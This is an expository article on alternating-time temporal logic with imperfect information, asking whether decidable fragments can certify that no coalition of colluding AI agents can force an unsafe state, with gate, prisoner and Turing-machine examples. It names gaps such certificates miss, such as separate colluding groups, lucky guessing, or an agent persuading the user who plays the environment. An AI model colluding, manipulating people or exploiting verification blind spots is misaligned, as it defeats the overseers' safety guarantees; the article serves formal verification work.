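# Can decidable fragments of ATL with imperfect information certify that no coalition of AI agents can reach an unsafe state?

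## Agents, coalitions, what they see and what they remember

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for describing what groups of agents can bring about in a system that other agents also influence. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presented it as a language for open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment the designer does not control. Older temporal logics can express that every possible run of a system stays safe, or that some run does. ATL can also express that a particular group of agents can force an outcome no matter what everyone else does.

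The worry about collusion among AI agents is that two of them, working together, could get the system into a state its designers want to rule out. A computer can quickly check whether they could if every agent sees the whole state of the system. Real agents rarely do, and no algorithm gives the right answer in every case when several agents with partial views and unlimited memory act together. How much of the problem remains solvable, and what a solution would prove, depend heavily on how one defines what agents see, what they remember and what it means for them to be able to do something.

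### Game structures, and a gate with two buttons

ATL formulas are true or false in a concurrent game structure, a finite model of states in which all agents choose actions at once and the joint action fixes the next state. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, give the version for agents with limited sight. Its parts are:

- a set of agents and a set of states;
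- atomic propositions, which are labels such as "unsafe" that hold at some states and not at others;
- for each agent a and state q, a non-empty set d(a, q) of available actions;
- a transition function o, which takes a state and one action per agent and returns exactly one next state;
- for each agent a, an equivalence relation ∼a on states, where q ∼a q′ means that a cannot tell q from q′.

An agent must have the same actions available in any two states that it cannot tell apart. Otherwise it could tell them apart by checking which actions it has. "Seeing" and "knowing" refer here only to facts about the relation ∼a, so they apply to a thermostat as well as to a language model.

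We use one small example throughout. An environment E picks a secret bit b. A reader agent R sees b. An operator agent O does not see b, and can wait, press button 0 or press button 1. Pressing the button that matches b opens a gate, which is the unsafe state. Pressing the other button locks the gate permanently. In the basic version, R can only watch, and there are five states.

| State | Situation | What can happen next | Can O recognise it? |
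|---|---|---|---|
| start | E is about to pick b | E picks 0 (to q0) or 1 (to q1) | yes |
| q0 | b = 0, gate shut | O waits (stay), presses 0 (to open) or presses 1 (to locked) | no, it looks like q1 |
| q1 | b = 1, gate shut | O waits (stay), presses 1 (to open) or presses 0 (to locked) | no, it looks like q0 |
| open | gate open, unsafe | nothing changes any more | yes |
| locked | gate locked for good | nothing changes any more | yes |

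E and R can tell all five states apart, so the only uncertainty in the model is that O cannot distinguish q0 from q1. The set-up adapts a story that Jamroga and Ågotnes turned into a five-state model in *Constructive Knowledge*. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1, and a robber who cannot see the code types a digit, which either opens the safe or lands him in jail. Adding R turns the single ignorant agent into a pair who together know enough.

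The second version adds a message channel from R to O. In q0 and q1, R may now stay silent, send 0 or send 1, but it may send only once. The state records the message, which O can see, although O still cannot see b. This adds four states, one for each combination of bit and message, and O cannot distinguish the two that carry the same message. R need not send the true value of b. Because all agents act at once, if O presses a button in the same round that R sends, the press takes effect before O has read the message.

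### What the formulas express

ATL has four temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, G φ that it holds now and at every later step, and F φ that it holds now or at some later step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before that. A coalition, which is a set of agents that choose their strategies together, is written in front of a temporal operator. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that coalition A can guarantee that φ eventually holds, whatever the other agents do. For example, ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open is true when the reader and the operator can guarantee that the gate eventually opens.

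In ATL, each temporal operator must directly follow a coalition operator. The larger language ATL* drops this rule, so it can express ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G F φ, which means "A can make φ happen infinitely often". The most direct way to state a safety claim is ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe for every relevant coalition A, which needs only ATL. This is one of several readings of "no coalition can reach an unsafe state".

If coalition A cannot force an outcome, it does not follow that the agents outside A can prevent it. Alur and colleagues give a one-step game in which two players each choose one of two moves, and a proposition p becomes true exactly when the moves match. Player 1 cannot force p, but player 2 cannot prevent it either. In turn-based games, where only one agent has a real choice at any moment, the agents outside A can prevent any outcome that A cannot force.

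### Strategies that fit what an agent can see

A history is a finite sequence of states that the system can pass through. Bulling and colleagues count two histories as indistinguishable for an agent when they have the same length and the agent cannot tell their states apart at any position. Because the lengths must match, every agent knows how many rounds have passed, even if it has seen nothing new.

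A strategy for agent a maps each history to an available action, and it is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two histories that a cannot distinguish. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017) note in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* that without this restriction, the logic is classic ATL with perfect information. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem with a robber trying to open a safe. The instruction "if the code is 0 type 0, if it is 1 type 1" is a valid function from states to actions and would let him empty the safe, but he cannot follow it because he does not know the code.

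A coalition strategy consists of one uniform strategy per member, so each member's choices must be based on its own observations rather than the group's. The outcome set out(q, s) contains every infinite path from state q on which the members follow the coalition strategy s and all other agents act in any way. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ holds at q when some uniform strategy s of A makes φ true on every path in out(q, s). Because s is fixed first and must work whatever the other agents do, E may pick its bit as though it knew O's plan.

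In the basic version, O alone cannot guarantee that the gate opens. Under any uniform strategy, O either waits some number of rounds and then presses a button, or waits forever. The histories with b = 0 and b = 1 look the same to O until it presses, so O presses the same button at the same time in both, and in one of them the gate locks. Adding R to the coalition does not help, because R knows b but has no action that makes a difference. So ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open is false at the start.

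With the channel it is true. R sends b, O waits one round and then presses the number it received.

The coalition of E and O, by contrast, needs no channel, because they agree before play begins that E picks 0 and O presses 0. Members of a coalition choose their strategies together in advance, so they can adopt any convention without communicating during play. They need a channel only for information that arises during play. The meaning of R's message is also a convention, set by the joint strategy of R's coalition. The model itself does not tie "send 0" to b = 0.

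Alur and colleagues originally added a further restriction to imperfect information. They let each agent observe only some of the propositions, and they allowed the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p only if every member of A can observe p, arguing that an agent cannot sensibly pursue a goal if it cannot tell when the goal has been achieved. Later authors mostly drop this restriction, which is better for safety questions because a coalition can do damage that none of its members notices.

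### Memory

The strategies above have perfect recall, so an agent may base its action on everything it has observed so far. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, and it must still choose the same action in states that look alike to the agent. Two letters mark the combinations: i or I for imperfect or perfect information, and r or R for imperfect or perfect recall. ATL with subscript iR therefore has imperfect information and perfect recall. *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (Schobbens, 2004) proposed limited memory as a realistic compromise that requires a reasonable amount of computation. Memoryless strategies are still a standard choice, and *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) adopts them because they are directly relevant to verification tools such as MCMAS.

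When agents see everything, memory doesn't affect which ATL formulas are true, though it can for ATL*. Whether a coalition can still reach or avoid a state depends only on the current state. Under imperfect information, a single remembered observation can determine whether a coalition has a winning strategy. In the shell game of Bulling and colleagues, a shuffler puts a ball under the left or right shell while the guesser watches, then closes the shells, and the guesser picks one. Once the shells are closed, the two possible states look the same. A memoryless guesser must pick the same shell in both, so it cannot guarantee a win. A guesser with perfect recall can, because the two histories differ at the earlier step, when the ball was in view. O would be in the guesser's position if R's message vanished from the screen before the buttons became live.

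A modeller can give a memoryless agent finite memory by encoding it in the model's states. Perfect recall gives an agent memory with no fixed bound.

### What a group knows

An agent knows a fact at a state if the fact holds in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. There are several ways to combine the relations of a group's members, and showing how they differ requires adding one more secret to the gate example.

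In the variant, O also holds a bit c that R cannot see. E deals both bits at the start, and the right button is now b XOR c, which is button 0 if the bits are equal and button 1 if they differ. The four states after the deal are q00, q01, q10 and q11, with b first and c second. R sees only b, so it cannot tell q00 from q01 or q10 from q11. O sees only c, so it cannot tell q00 from q10 or q01 from q11. As a result, neither of them knows which button is right.

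Distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled their observations. Its indistinguishability relation is the intersection of the members' individual relations, so two states remain indistinguishable only if no member can tell them apart. Together, R and O can tell all four states apart, so they have distributed knowledge of the right button even though neither knows it individually.

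The relation for "everyone knows" is the union of the members' relations, so it links two states if at least one member cannot tell them apart. It links q00 to itself, q01 and q10, so in q00 both R and O know that the bits are not both 1.

A fact is common knowledge in a coalition when all members know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. The relation for common knowledge is the transitive closure of the union of the members' indistinguishability relations, so it links any two states joined by a chain in which some member cannot tell each state from the next. In q00, R cannot exclude q01, and in q01, O could not exclude q11. R therefore does not know in q00 that O knows the bits are not both 1, so this fact is not common knowledge even though both agents know it. Such chains link all four states, so R and O have common knowledge only that E has dealt and the gate is still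 shut.

Adding the channel to the variant lets the pair win. R sends b to O, which combines it with c and presses the right button, though R never learns c.

The same three constructions apply to histories, but authors differ on how to apply them. Bulling and colleagues first determine which whole histories each member cannot tell apart, then take the union. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) compares histories position by position, so R may be unable to tell them apart at one step and O at another. Two histories can then count as indistinguishable for the group even though each member could tell the whole histories apart. The two methods agree for distributed knowledge.

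### From which states the plan must work

It is still open whether ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ requires A to know which strategy works, or only that such a strategy exists. If E has already picked 0 in the basic version without a channel, play is at q0. The strategy "press 0" is uniform and opens the gate from q0, but O cannot find out that it is the one to use.

Under the objective semantics the answer is yes, because a uniform strategy needs to succeed only from the actual state. Under the subjective semantics it is no, because the same strategy must succeed from every state that some member of the coalition considers possible, that is, on every path in out(q′, s) for every q′ that at least one member cannot tell from q. Philosophers have an older distinction for this, between knowledge *de dicto* and knowledge *de re*. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber in front of a safe whose code is 23087. He knows that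 a winning strategy exists (*de dicto*), but he does not know of any particular strategy that it wins (*de re*).

The usual subjective semantics relies on the "everyone knows" relation, but distributed or common knowledge can replace it. Jamroga and Ågotnes connect the choice to circumstances. Robbers who can talk before they act can use distributed knowledge to find the right plan, while robbers who must coordinate on the fly, without communicating, seem to need common knowledge of it.

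At q0, R and O cannot open the gate under the "everyone knows" relation, but they can under distributed knowledge, because R sees b, which identifies "press 0" as the plan. Pooling their knowledge while the coalition selects its strategy in effect passes b from R to O, although the model has no channel for this. Evaluating the formula at the start avoids the problem, because no agent is uncertain about anything there.

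The objective and subjective readings agree at the start because they coincide whenever every member knows the current state and the formula contains no coalition operator inside another. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) states this for memoryless strategies. Subjective ability implies objective ability, since a strategy that succeeds from every state the members consider possible also succeeds from the actual one. A coalition that lacks objective ability to reach an unsafe state therefore lacks subjective ability too.

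Bulling and colleagues find the subjective reading closest to how people ordinarily talk about ability, and the objective reading suited to machines and computer programs. Belardinelli and colleagues, however, consider the subjective reading essential for analysing security protocols, where what an attacker can do depends on what it knows.

Nested coalition operators cause a separate difficulty, because the standard semantics evaluates the inner formula from the current state alone, as if the play had just begun there. In the shell game, the guesser can guarantee a win from the start. Yet under the standard subjective semantics, the shuffler can also bring about a state in which the guesser has lost that ability, because the evaluation discards the guesser's memory of the ball once the shells are closed. Bulling and colleagues fix this by evaluating formulas on histories instead of states.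 They prove that this changes nothing for perfect information or for objective ability, but changes a good deal for subjective ability. The difficulty does not affect an unnested formula evaluated at the start, like those about the gate so far.

### Model checking and its cost

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a given formula holds in a given model. A class of models and formulas is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer for every member. Undecidability is therefore a property of a whole class, and individual cases within it may still be easy. The gate example belongs to an undecidable class, but a few lines of argument were enough to settle it.

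For decidable classes, what matters is how the cost grows with the size of the input. The usual categories are these:

- P: an algorithm needs time at most polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP: every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- Δ₂ᴾ: polynomial time suffices if the algorithm may also put NP questions to a helper that answers at once.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory suffices, however long the computation takes.
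- EXPTIME: the time is at most exponential in a polynomial of the input size.
- NEXPTIME: like NP, with exponential time for checking the proof.
- 2EXPTIME: the time is at most doubly exponential, an exponential in the exponent.
- Non-elementary: no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

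With perfect information, Alur and colleagues check ATL in time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. For ATL*, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Jamroga and Dix, correcting their earlier claim, proved that ATL with imperfect information and memoryless strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. The algorithm, summarised in *I Would If I Could* (2026), guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions it never uses, and checks all remaining paths. With perfect recall, there is no finite list of strategies to guess from. Alur and colleagues showed that the problem is still decidable, and EXPTIME-complete, if every coalition in the formula has a single member and the game is turn-based. For larger coalitions it is undecidable. That result circulated for years before Dima and Ţiplea published the first proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and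 Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

In these figures, the input size is the number of states and transitions, all listed explicitly. Modellers usually write a short program with variables instead, and the number of states is then typically exponential in the program's length. With thirty secret bits instead of one, the gate would have more than a billion states. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states and transitions can therefore be impractical on such a model, which is why *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* measures complexity relative to the size of the short description.

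## What "no coalition can reach an unsafe state" can mean

The claim that no coalition can reach an unsafe state has at least three precise meanings. A system can satisfy one and violate the other two, so a certificate means little unless the reader knows which one the verifier checked. Suppose the agents in some coalition A might collude.

- The unsafe state is *unreachable* if no run of the system leads to it. The formula is ¬EF unsafe, where E is the temporal-logic symbol for "on some run" and has nothing to do with the environment E in the gate example.
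- It is *unforceable* for A if A has no strategy that guarantees reaching it. The formula is ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe.
- It is *preventable* against A if the agents outside A have a joint strategy that keeps the system safe whatever A does. The formula is ⟨⟨rest⟩⟩G safe, where "rest" means all agents outside A and "safe" means not unsafe.

### The gate under each reading

If R and O collude at the gate without a channel, the open gate is reachable, because E may pick 0 and O may happen to press 0. R and O cannot force the gate open, because O has to press the same button at the same time whichever bit E picked. E, the only other agent, cannot prevent it from opening, because E must pick one of the two bits and O may press the matching button in both cases.

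Other coalitions give other combinations:

| Colluders | Can they force the gate open? | Can the others keep it shut? |
|---|---|---|
| E and R | no | yes, O never presses |
| O alone | no | no |
| R and O | no | no |
| E and O | yes, they agree on a bit | no |
| E, R and O | yes | no, nobody is left |

No row has "yes" twice. If one did, both sides could follow their strategies at once, and the resulting run would have to be both safe and unsafe. A preventable state is therefore always unforceable. An unreachable state is always preventable, because any strategy the other agents follow avoids it. Neither implication holds in reverse.

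Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, give an example that separates the three readings even when all agents have perfect information. Frank, a prisoner, has a key to his cell and the passwords for the guards at both exits. Charlie, a guard inside the prison, sees which exit Frank approaches and can either keep quiet or raise the alarm. Frank's escape is reachable, since he and Charlie can guarantee it together, but Frank cannot force it alone, and Charlie can prevent it.

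Preventability only means that the agents outside the coalition have a protective strategy, which doesn't help if they don't follow it. A designer who programs a guard among them can make sure the guard follows it. Once the designer has fixed that strategy, the unsafe state is unreachable in the resulting system.

### Outcomes that nobody can force or prevent

In turn-based games with perfect information, an outcome is unforceable exactly when it is preventable. The gate without a channel is turn-based, since E moves at the start, O moves afterwards and R never has a real choice. If O could see b, it could force the gate open on its own. Because O cannot see b, it cannot do this, but E still has no way to keep the gate shut.

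A game is determined if one of the two sides has a winning strategy. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) uses a guessing game to show that turn-based games need not be determined when a player's view is limited. One player repeatedly makes a hidden choice between two options, and the other wins by guessing correctly once. Neither player has a winning strategy, because whichever fixed plan one follows, some sequence of moves by the other defeats it.

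The two readings differ in who must commit to a plan first. If a state is unforceable but not preventable, the coalition has no single plan that reaches it whatever the others do, but for each plan the others might choose, the coalition has a response that reaches it. R and O could open the gate if they learned E's plan in advance. If a state is preventable, the others have a plan that keeps the coalition from reaching it even if the coalition knows that plan.

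### Success by luck

Showing that a coalition cannot guarantee an outcome is much weaker than showing that the outcome cannot happen. If O flips a fair coin to choose a button, the gate opens half the time, whichever bit E picks. The formula ¬⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open is still true, because a strategy counts only if it succeeds on every path. The formula would also be true of a far less dangerous gate with a thirty-bit code, where a random guess succeeds less than once in a billion attempts.

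The gap widens if a wrong press sends play back to the start, where E picks a new bit, instead of locking the gate. O still cannot force the gate open, since E's bits may differ from O's planned presses every time. But an agent that guesses at random opens the gate within ten attempts with probability 1023/1024, and eventually with probability 1. If E had to keep the same bit, O could try both buttons, and the formula would be false. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their guessing game. They call a strategy sure winning if it succeeds on every path and almost-sure winning if it succeeds with probability 1. ATL's coalition operator expresses only sure winning, though Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues study probabilistic variants for agents with imperfect information.

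Preventability holds even if the coalition is lucky. If the other agents follow a strategy that keeps the system safe, every path is safe, including those on which the coalition guesses well. The other agents also gain nothing by randomising. Chatterjee and colleagues note that sure and almost-sure winning coincide for goals of the form "stay safe forever", because a breach of safety happens after finitely many steps, so any breach that a random strategy allows has a probability above zero.

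### Which coalitions a verifier has to check

Designers will usually want to rule out collusion by a whole family of coalitions, such as any three agents out of twenty. Under the objective semantics, where a strategy needs to succeed only from the actual state, a larger coalition can do at least as much as a smaller one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that coalition A has a uniform strategy s that guarantees φ from state q, and that coalition B contains A.
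2. Give each extra member of B any uniform strategy, for example one that always picks the same available action in states that look alike to that member. Call the combined strategy s′.
3. On every path where all members of B follow s′, the members of A follow s and everyone else acts in some permitted way. So out(q, s′) is a subset of out(q, s).
4. Since φ holds on every path in out(q, s), it holds on every path in out(q, s′). Hence ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ implies ⟨⟨B⟩⟩φ.

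It follows that if B cannot force an unsafe state, no coalition inside B can, so the verifier needs to check only the largest coalitions in the family. For 20 agents of whom at most three collude, it checks the 1,140 coalitions of exactly three instead of all 1,350 coalitions of one, two or three. If up to ten may collude, it makes 184,756 checks instead of 616,665. One check is enough when only the members of a known group might collude, because the verifier can check the whole group at once. One check is also enough when at most three agents may collude and all 20 are interchangeable in the model, because any coalition of three can stand for the rest.

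A threshold misses the case where two separate groups of three both work towards the unsafe state. The check on either group treats the other 17 agents as opponents, so none of the 1,140 checks covers the six together.

Monotonicity fails under the subjective semantics, where the strategy must succeed from every state that some member considers possible. Suppose we add to the gate example an agent N that sees nothing and can only wait. E and O can force the gate open from the start, and both recognise the start, so they can also do this under the subjective semantics. The coalition of E, O and N cannot, because N cannot tell the start from the state in which the gate is locked for good, and no strategy opens the gate from there. A verifier that checked only the larger coalition would report that it is safe, even though two of its members can open the gate from the start.

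This happens because the subjective operator also expresses knowledge. Bulling and Jamroga (2013) point out in *Comparing variants of strategic ability* that under this semantics the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ), which concerns only the present moment, is true exactly when everybody in A knows φ. Each new member can make that harder to satisfy. A verifier using the subjective semantics therefore has to check the smaller coalitions too, unless every agent recognises the state where the verifier evaluates the formula. The decidable fragment of Belardinelli and colleagues allows these checks because it covers every coalition inside a designated set. If the semantics used distributed knowledge, monotonicity would return, since extra members could only rule out states the group considers possible.

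### When everyone colludes

The largest coalition contains every agent, including the environment. Berthon and colleagues note in passing that if agents have perfect recall, this coalition can force exactly what is possible, even under imperfect information. ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩F unsafe is therefore equivalent to EF unsafe.

This is because, if some run reaches the unsafe state, each agent can memorise its actions on that run before play begins and then perform them in order. It needs to know only how many rounds have passed, which every agent with perfect recall knows here. Since the joint action fixes the next state, the system follows that run exactly. Conversely, if the coalition can force the unsafe state, then some run reaches it.

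Agents without memory cannot always follow a safe course of events, even when one exists. Bulling and Jamroga describe an absent-minded husband whose wife gets angry if he doesn't kiss her in the morning and suspicious if he kisses her more than once. Kissing her exactly once would avoid both, but he cannot ensure this because he cannot remember whether he has already kissed her.

With perfect recall, an unsafe state is unreachable exactly when all the agents colluding together cannot force it. The empty coalition can force only what happens on every run, so ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F unsafe means only that the unsafe state is not inevitable. For every other coalition, the strength of the guarantee lies between these two.

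The case where everyone colludes is also the easiest to check. Alur and colleagues treat a closed system as a game with a single player who always chooses the next state. A graph search can find which states that player can reach, in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. When at least one agent is outside the coalition, imperfect information makes the problem EXPTIME-complete for a coalition of one agent and undecidable in general for larger coalitions.

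So imperfect-information ATL is worth using only when somebody is assumed not to collude. If a designer can show that the unsafe state is unreachable, there is no need to analyze strategies. In useful systems, though, the unsafe state is often reachable because the dangerous action has to stay available for legitimate use. The certificate then depends on a specific agent outside the coalition not colluding with it. In the gate example that agent is E, and the verdict for R and O holds only if neither of them can influence how E picks the bit. If O can persuade the user who plays E to choose 0, the relevant coalition is E and O, which can open the gate.

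The formula also treats the outsiders as opponents who do whatever hurts the coalition most. In the game Alur and colleagues use to explain ATL, the coalition chooses its moves first in each round, and an antagonist then chooses everyone else's. But real bystanders may be careless, or may help the coalition by accident. Frank's escape counts as unforceable because Charlie could raise the alarm, even if Charlie never would.

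Engineers who want to show that a state is unreachable often give the environment more options than it really has. This is safe because extra options only add runs. The same practice is unsafe for showing that a state is unforceable, because extra options for outsiders can only make it harder for the coalition to guarantee anything. For example, if E always picks 0, O can force the gate open by pressing 0. If the model also lets E pick 1, the verdict changes from "can force" to "cannot force". A modeller should therefore include only options that the outsiders really have.

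### Which semantics is the cautious choice

A coalition that lacks objective ability also lacks subjective ability, so the objective semantics is the cautious choice for certifying that it cannot force the system into a given state.

Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020), in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, compare it with the subjective semantics and with a third version, in which the strategy's success must be common knowledge in the coalition. Each version requires the strategy to succeed on at least as many paths as the one before. Their example has two agents trying to meet at 3pm Greenwich time. Agent 1 can go at once or wait an hour, and doesn't know whether they are in London or Paris. Agent 2 can go at 3pm or at 4pm local time, and doesn't know whether it is winter or summer. The model contains three cases:

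| Actual case | Who is unsure, and about what | Action pairs that lead to a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | agent 1, about the city | go and 4pm |
| London, winter | agent 1 about the city, agent 2 about the season | go and 3pm, or wait and 4pm |
| London, summer | agent 2, about the season | go and 4pm |

Suppose it is winter in Paris. Under the subjective semantics, the agents can meet if agent 1 goes and agent 2 picks 4pm in Paris but 3pm in London. This strategy also works in London in winter, which agent 1 considers possible. Under the common-knowledge semantics they cannot meet, because the strategy would also have to work in London in summer, and no uniform strategy works in all three cases. If the meeting were the unsafe event, the agents would be certified harmless under the common-knowledge semantics, although each knows that the joint strategy works.

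An agent can carry out a strategy without knowing that it works. Bulling and Jamroga mention a student who follows a supervisor's hint and robots that run a program from their manufacturer. The same would be true of an AI agent whose training happened to reward the right moves.

The objective semantics can give false alarms. At q0, for example, its verdict is that O can open the gate, although O cannot know which button to press. The remedy is to start the model earlier, before anyone receives private information. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* relates the two semantics by adding an initial state from which a dummy agent outside the coalition chooses among the states that the members cannot tell apart. In the gate example, "start" is such a state and E is such an agent. For the safety formula, the two verdicts can differ at "start" only if some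 colluder, such as N, does not recognise that state. In that case, the objective verdict is the one to use.

For preventability, the cautious choice is reversed, because the certificate is a claim about what the defenders can do. Bulling and Jamroga describe two robots that can push a carriage around a ring of three positions. Each robot's sensor cannot distinguish two of the positions. When the carriage is at position 0, the robots can objectively keep it away from position 1, for instance by both waiting forever, but they cannot do so subjectively, because the second robot cannot tell position 0 from position 1 and must allow for the carriage already being at position 1. Objective ability is enough if a designer knows where the carriage starts and installs the program, but if the robots have to work out for themselves how to keep the system safe, the certificate must establish at least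 subjective ability.

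## Why no algorithm decides the general question

No algorithm correctly decides ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe for every model if coalition A may contain two or more members with partial views and perfect recall. A finite game can force two such agents to carry out any computation step by step. An algorithm that always predicted whether they succeed would also predict whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

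### History of the result

Peterson and Reif (1979), in *Multiple-person alternation*, treated team games with hidden information as a model of computation and claimed that three players are enough to make such games undecidable. Berthon and colleagues credit Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001), in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, with proving undecidability for reachability games, in which a team tries to reach a target state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe describes a game of this kind.

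Alur and colleagues applied the result to ATL. Their proof is two sentences long and rests on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. It concerns the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p in turn-based games where every member of A can observe p, so undecidability doesn't depend on simultaneous moves or on goals that the coalition cannot observe. Dima and Ţiplea's direct proof, published in 2011, uses a different formula, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, and shows the source of the undecidability most clearly.

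### A tape made of histories

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. The head is in one of finitely many internal states. Each rule in the machine's table covers one combination of internal state and current symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next internal state. The machine halts when it reaches a combination for which the table has no rule, or when a rule would move the head left from the first cell. A configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and its internal state at one moment.

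Dima and Ţiplea turn any such machine M into a game structure with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form the coalition and try to forever avoid an error state, the only state where "ok" does not hold. They can avoid it forever if and only if M never halts when started on a blank tape.

The play begins in a corridor that passes through a start state and then alternates between two states, here called red and blue. Agent 3 sees everything. Agent 1 sees only whether the system is currently in the red state, and agent 2 only whether it is in the blue state. In each round in the corridor, agent 3 either continues or turns off, and after turning off it has nothing left to decide. Its one real decision is when to leave, which determines what part of the tape the play represents:

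- Leaving from the start state leads to the left border of the tape.
- Leaving from the red state on its k-th visit leads to cell k.
- Leaving from the blue state on its k-th visit leads to separator k, a gap between cell k and cell k+1.

Each play therefore represents one place on the tape, and it takes all the plays that agent 3 could have chosen to represent the whole tape. The histories that are possible under the coalition's strategy form a tree with one level per round, and a configuration of M occupies one level. After seven rounds, for example, there are eight histories: one at the border, three at cells, three at separators and one still in the corridor. Every two rounds simulate one step of M and add a cell, so the tape never runs out.

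Agent 1 can only count visits to the red state. The histories at cell k and separator k both contain k such visits, in the same rounds, so agent 1 cannot tell them apart. Agent 2 counts visits to the blue state, so it cannot tell separator k from cell k+1, or the border from cell 1. This gives a chain in which each history looks like the next to one of the two agents:

border ∼2 cell 1 ∼1 separator 1 ∼2 cell 2 ∼1 separator 2 ∼2 cell 3 ∼1 …

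This is the same kind of chain that defines common knowledge. It joined four states in the two-bit version of the gate, but here it gets longer every round.

### One step of the machine

The transitions use the uniformity of strategies to pass information along the chain. Suppose M is in state q and reads b in cell 2, and its rule is to write b′, move right and enter state q′. Simulating this step takes two rounds.

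In the first round, the history at cell 2 avoids the error state only if agent 1 plays the action "q to q′, right" while agent 2 idles. The system then replaces b with b′ and removes the head from the cell. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this history from the one at separator 2, so it plays the same action there, and separator 2 records it.

In the second round, the history at separator 2 avoids the error state only if agent 2 plays "q to q′, right", which clears the separator. Agent 2 cannot tell separator 2 from cell 3, so it plays the same action at cell 3, and the head appears there in state q′.

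| Place | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | a | a | a |
| separator 1 | empty | empty | empty |
| cell 2 | b, head in state q | b′ | b′ |
| separator 2 | empty | "q to q′, right" | empty |
| cell 3 | c | c | c, head in state q′ |

The rows are alternative plays, and only one of them happens. Nothing moves from cell 2 to cell 3 within any play. The plays are connected because the same strategy must work in all of them.

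The agents swap roles for a move to the left. Agent 2 acts first, at the head's cell and the separator to its left. Agent 1 then acts at that separator and the cell beyond it.

The agents also cannot create a head where there is none. An ordinary cell accepts a right-move action only from agent 2 and a left-move action only from agent 1. An empty separator accepts a right-move only from agent 1 and a left-move only from agent 2. Suppose agent 1 cannot tell whether it is at cell k or separator k, and neither holds a head or a recorded move. A right-move would cause an error at the cell and a left-move would cause one at the separator, so agent 1 has to idle. The same reasoning applies to agent 2 at separator k and cell k+1. The first head appears because the border requires agent 2 to play a special opening action, and agent 2 cannot tell the border from cell 1.

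If M halts, every strategy fails, because the history at the head's cell reaches a point where every action leads to the error state or the required action causes an error at the border. If M never halts, agents 1 and 2 can always work out what to play. Each knows how many rounds have passed, so it can compute M's configuration, and its count of visits narrows its place on the tape to two neighbouring positions. So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true if and only if M never halts, and an algorithm for model checking would solve the halting problem.

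The resulting models can be very small. A machine with five internal states and two tape symbols yields a game structure with at most 30 states. Dima and Ţiplea use the objective semantics but note that the construction also works for the subjective one. The strategies are also primitive recursive, which means that a program can compute them using only loops with limits fixed in advance. Restricting the agents to strategies that a computer could execute would therefore not make the problem decidable.

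### What the proof needs

The construction depends on each agent seeing something the other does not. In *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, Reif and Peterson (1981) call a game hierarchical if one can rank the team's members so that each sees at least as much as those below. They give an algorithm for hierarchical games whose positions are bounded in size. They also state that for every game that is not hierarchical, some game with the same players and viewing rights is undecidable. In *Games with a Weak Adversary*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2014) report that the problem is undecidable even with two cooperating players, whether the goal is to reach a state or to stay safe. They report that it becomes decidable if the players' information forms a chain.

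Some models with crossing views are still easy to analyse. The two-bit gate is one, because E deals only once. The theorem relies on a game that keeps producing new differences between what the members have seen.

Undecidability also requires agents whose memory has no fixed limit. A finite game must eventually return to an earlier position, but Demaine and Hearn point out in *Constraint Logic* that the players don't know when this happens, so playing well can require remembering the whole history. Reif and Peterson show that if each coalition member's move may depend only on the last m positions, for a fixed m, the problem is decidable even when two members each see something the other doesn't.

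Limiting the number of rounds also makes the question decidable, because there are then only finitely many plans to try, though it can still take a great deal of computation. *Lecture 20* (Demaine and Heroor, 2014) describes a game with a single round. An opponent sets two groups of true-or-false variables. One team member sees only the first group, the other sees only the second, and each responds by setting variables of its own. The team wins if a given formula comes out true. Deciding whether the team can always win is NEXPTIME-complete.

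Several other features turn out not to matter:

- *The number of outsiders and what they see.* Reif and Peterson show that replacing all opponents with a single one who sees everything leaves the answer unchanged. They also show that team members with identical views can be merged into one player, so a coalition of fifty agents with two distinct views is no harder in this respect than a coalition of two.
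- *The amount of information exchanged.* Coulombe and Lynch (2018), in *Cooperating in Video Games?*, obtain undecidability from a game on a finite automaton in which each of two teammates privately learns one bit per round and replies with one bit. They carry the result over to video games including Mario Kart and Team Fortress 2.
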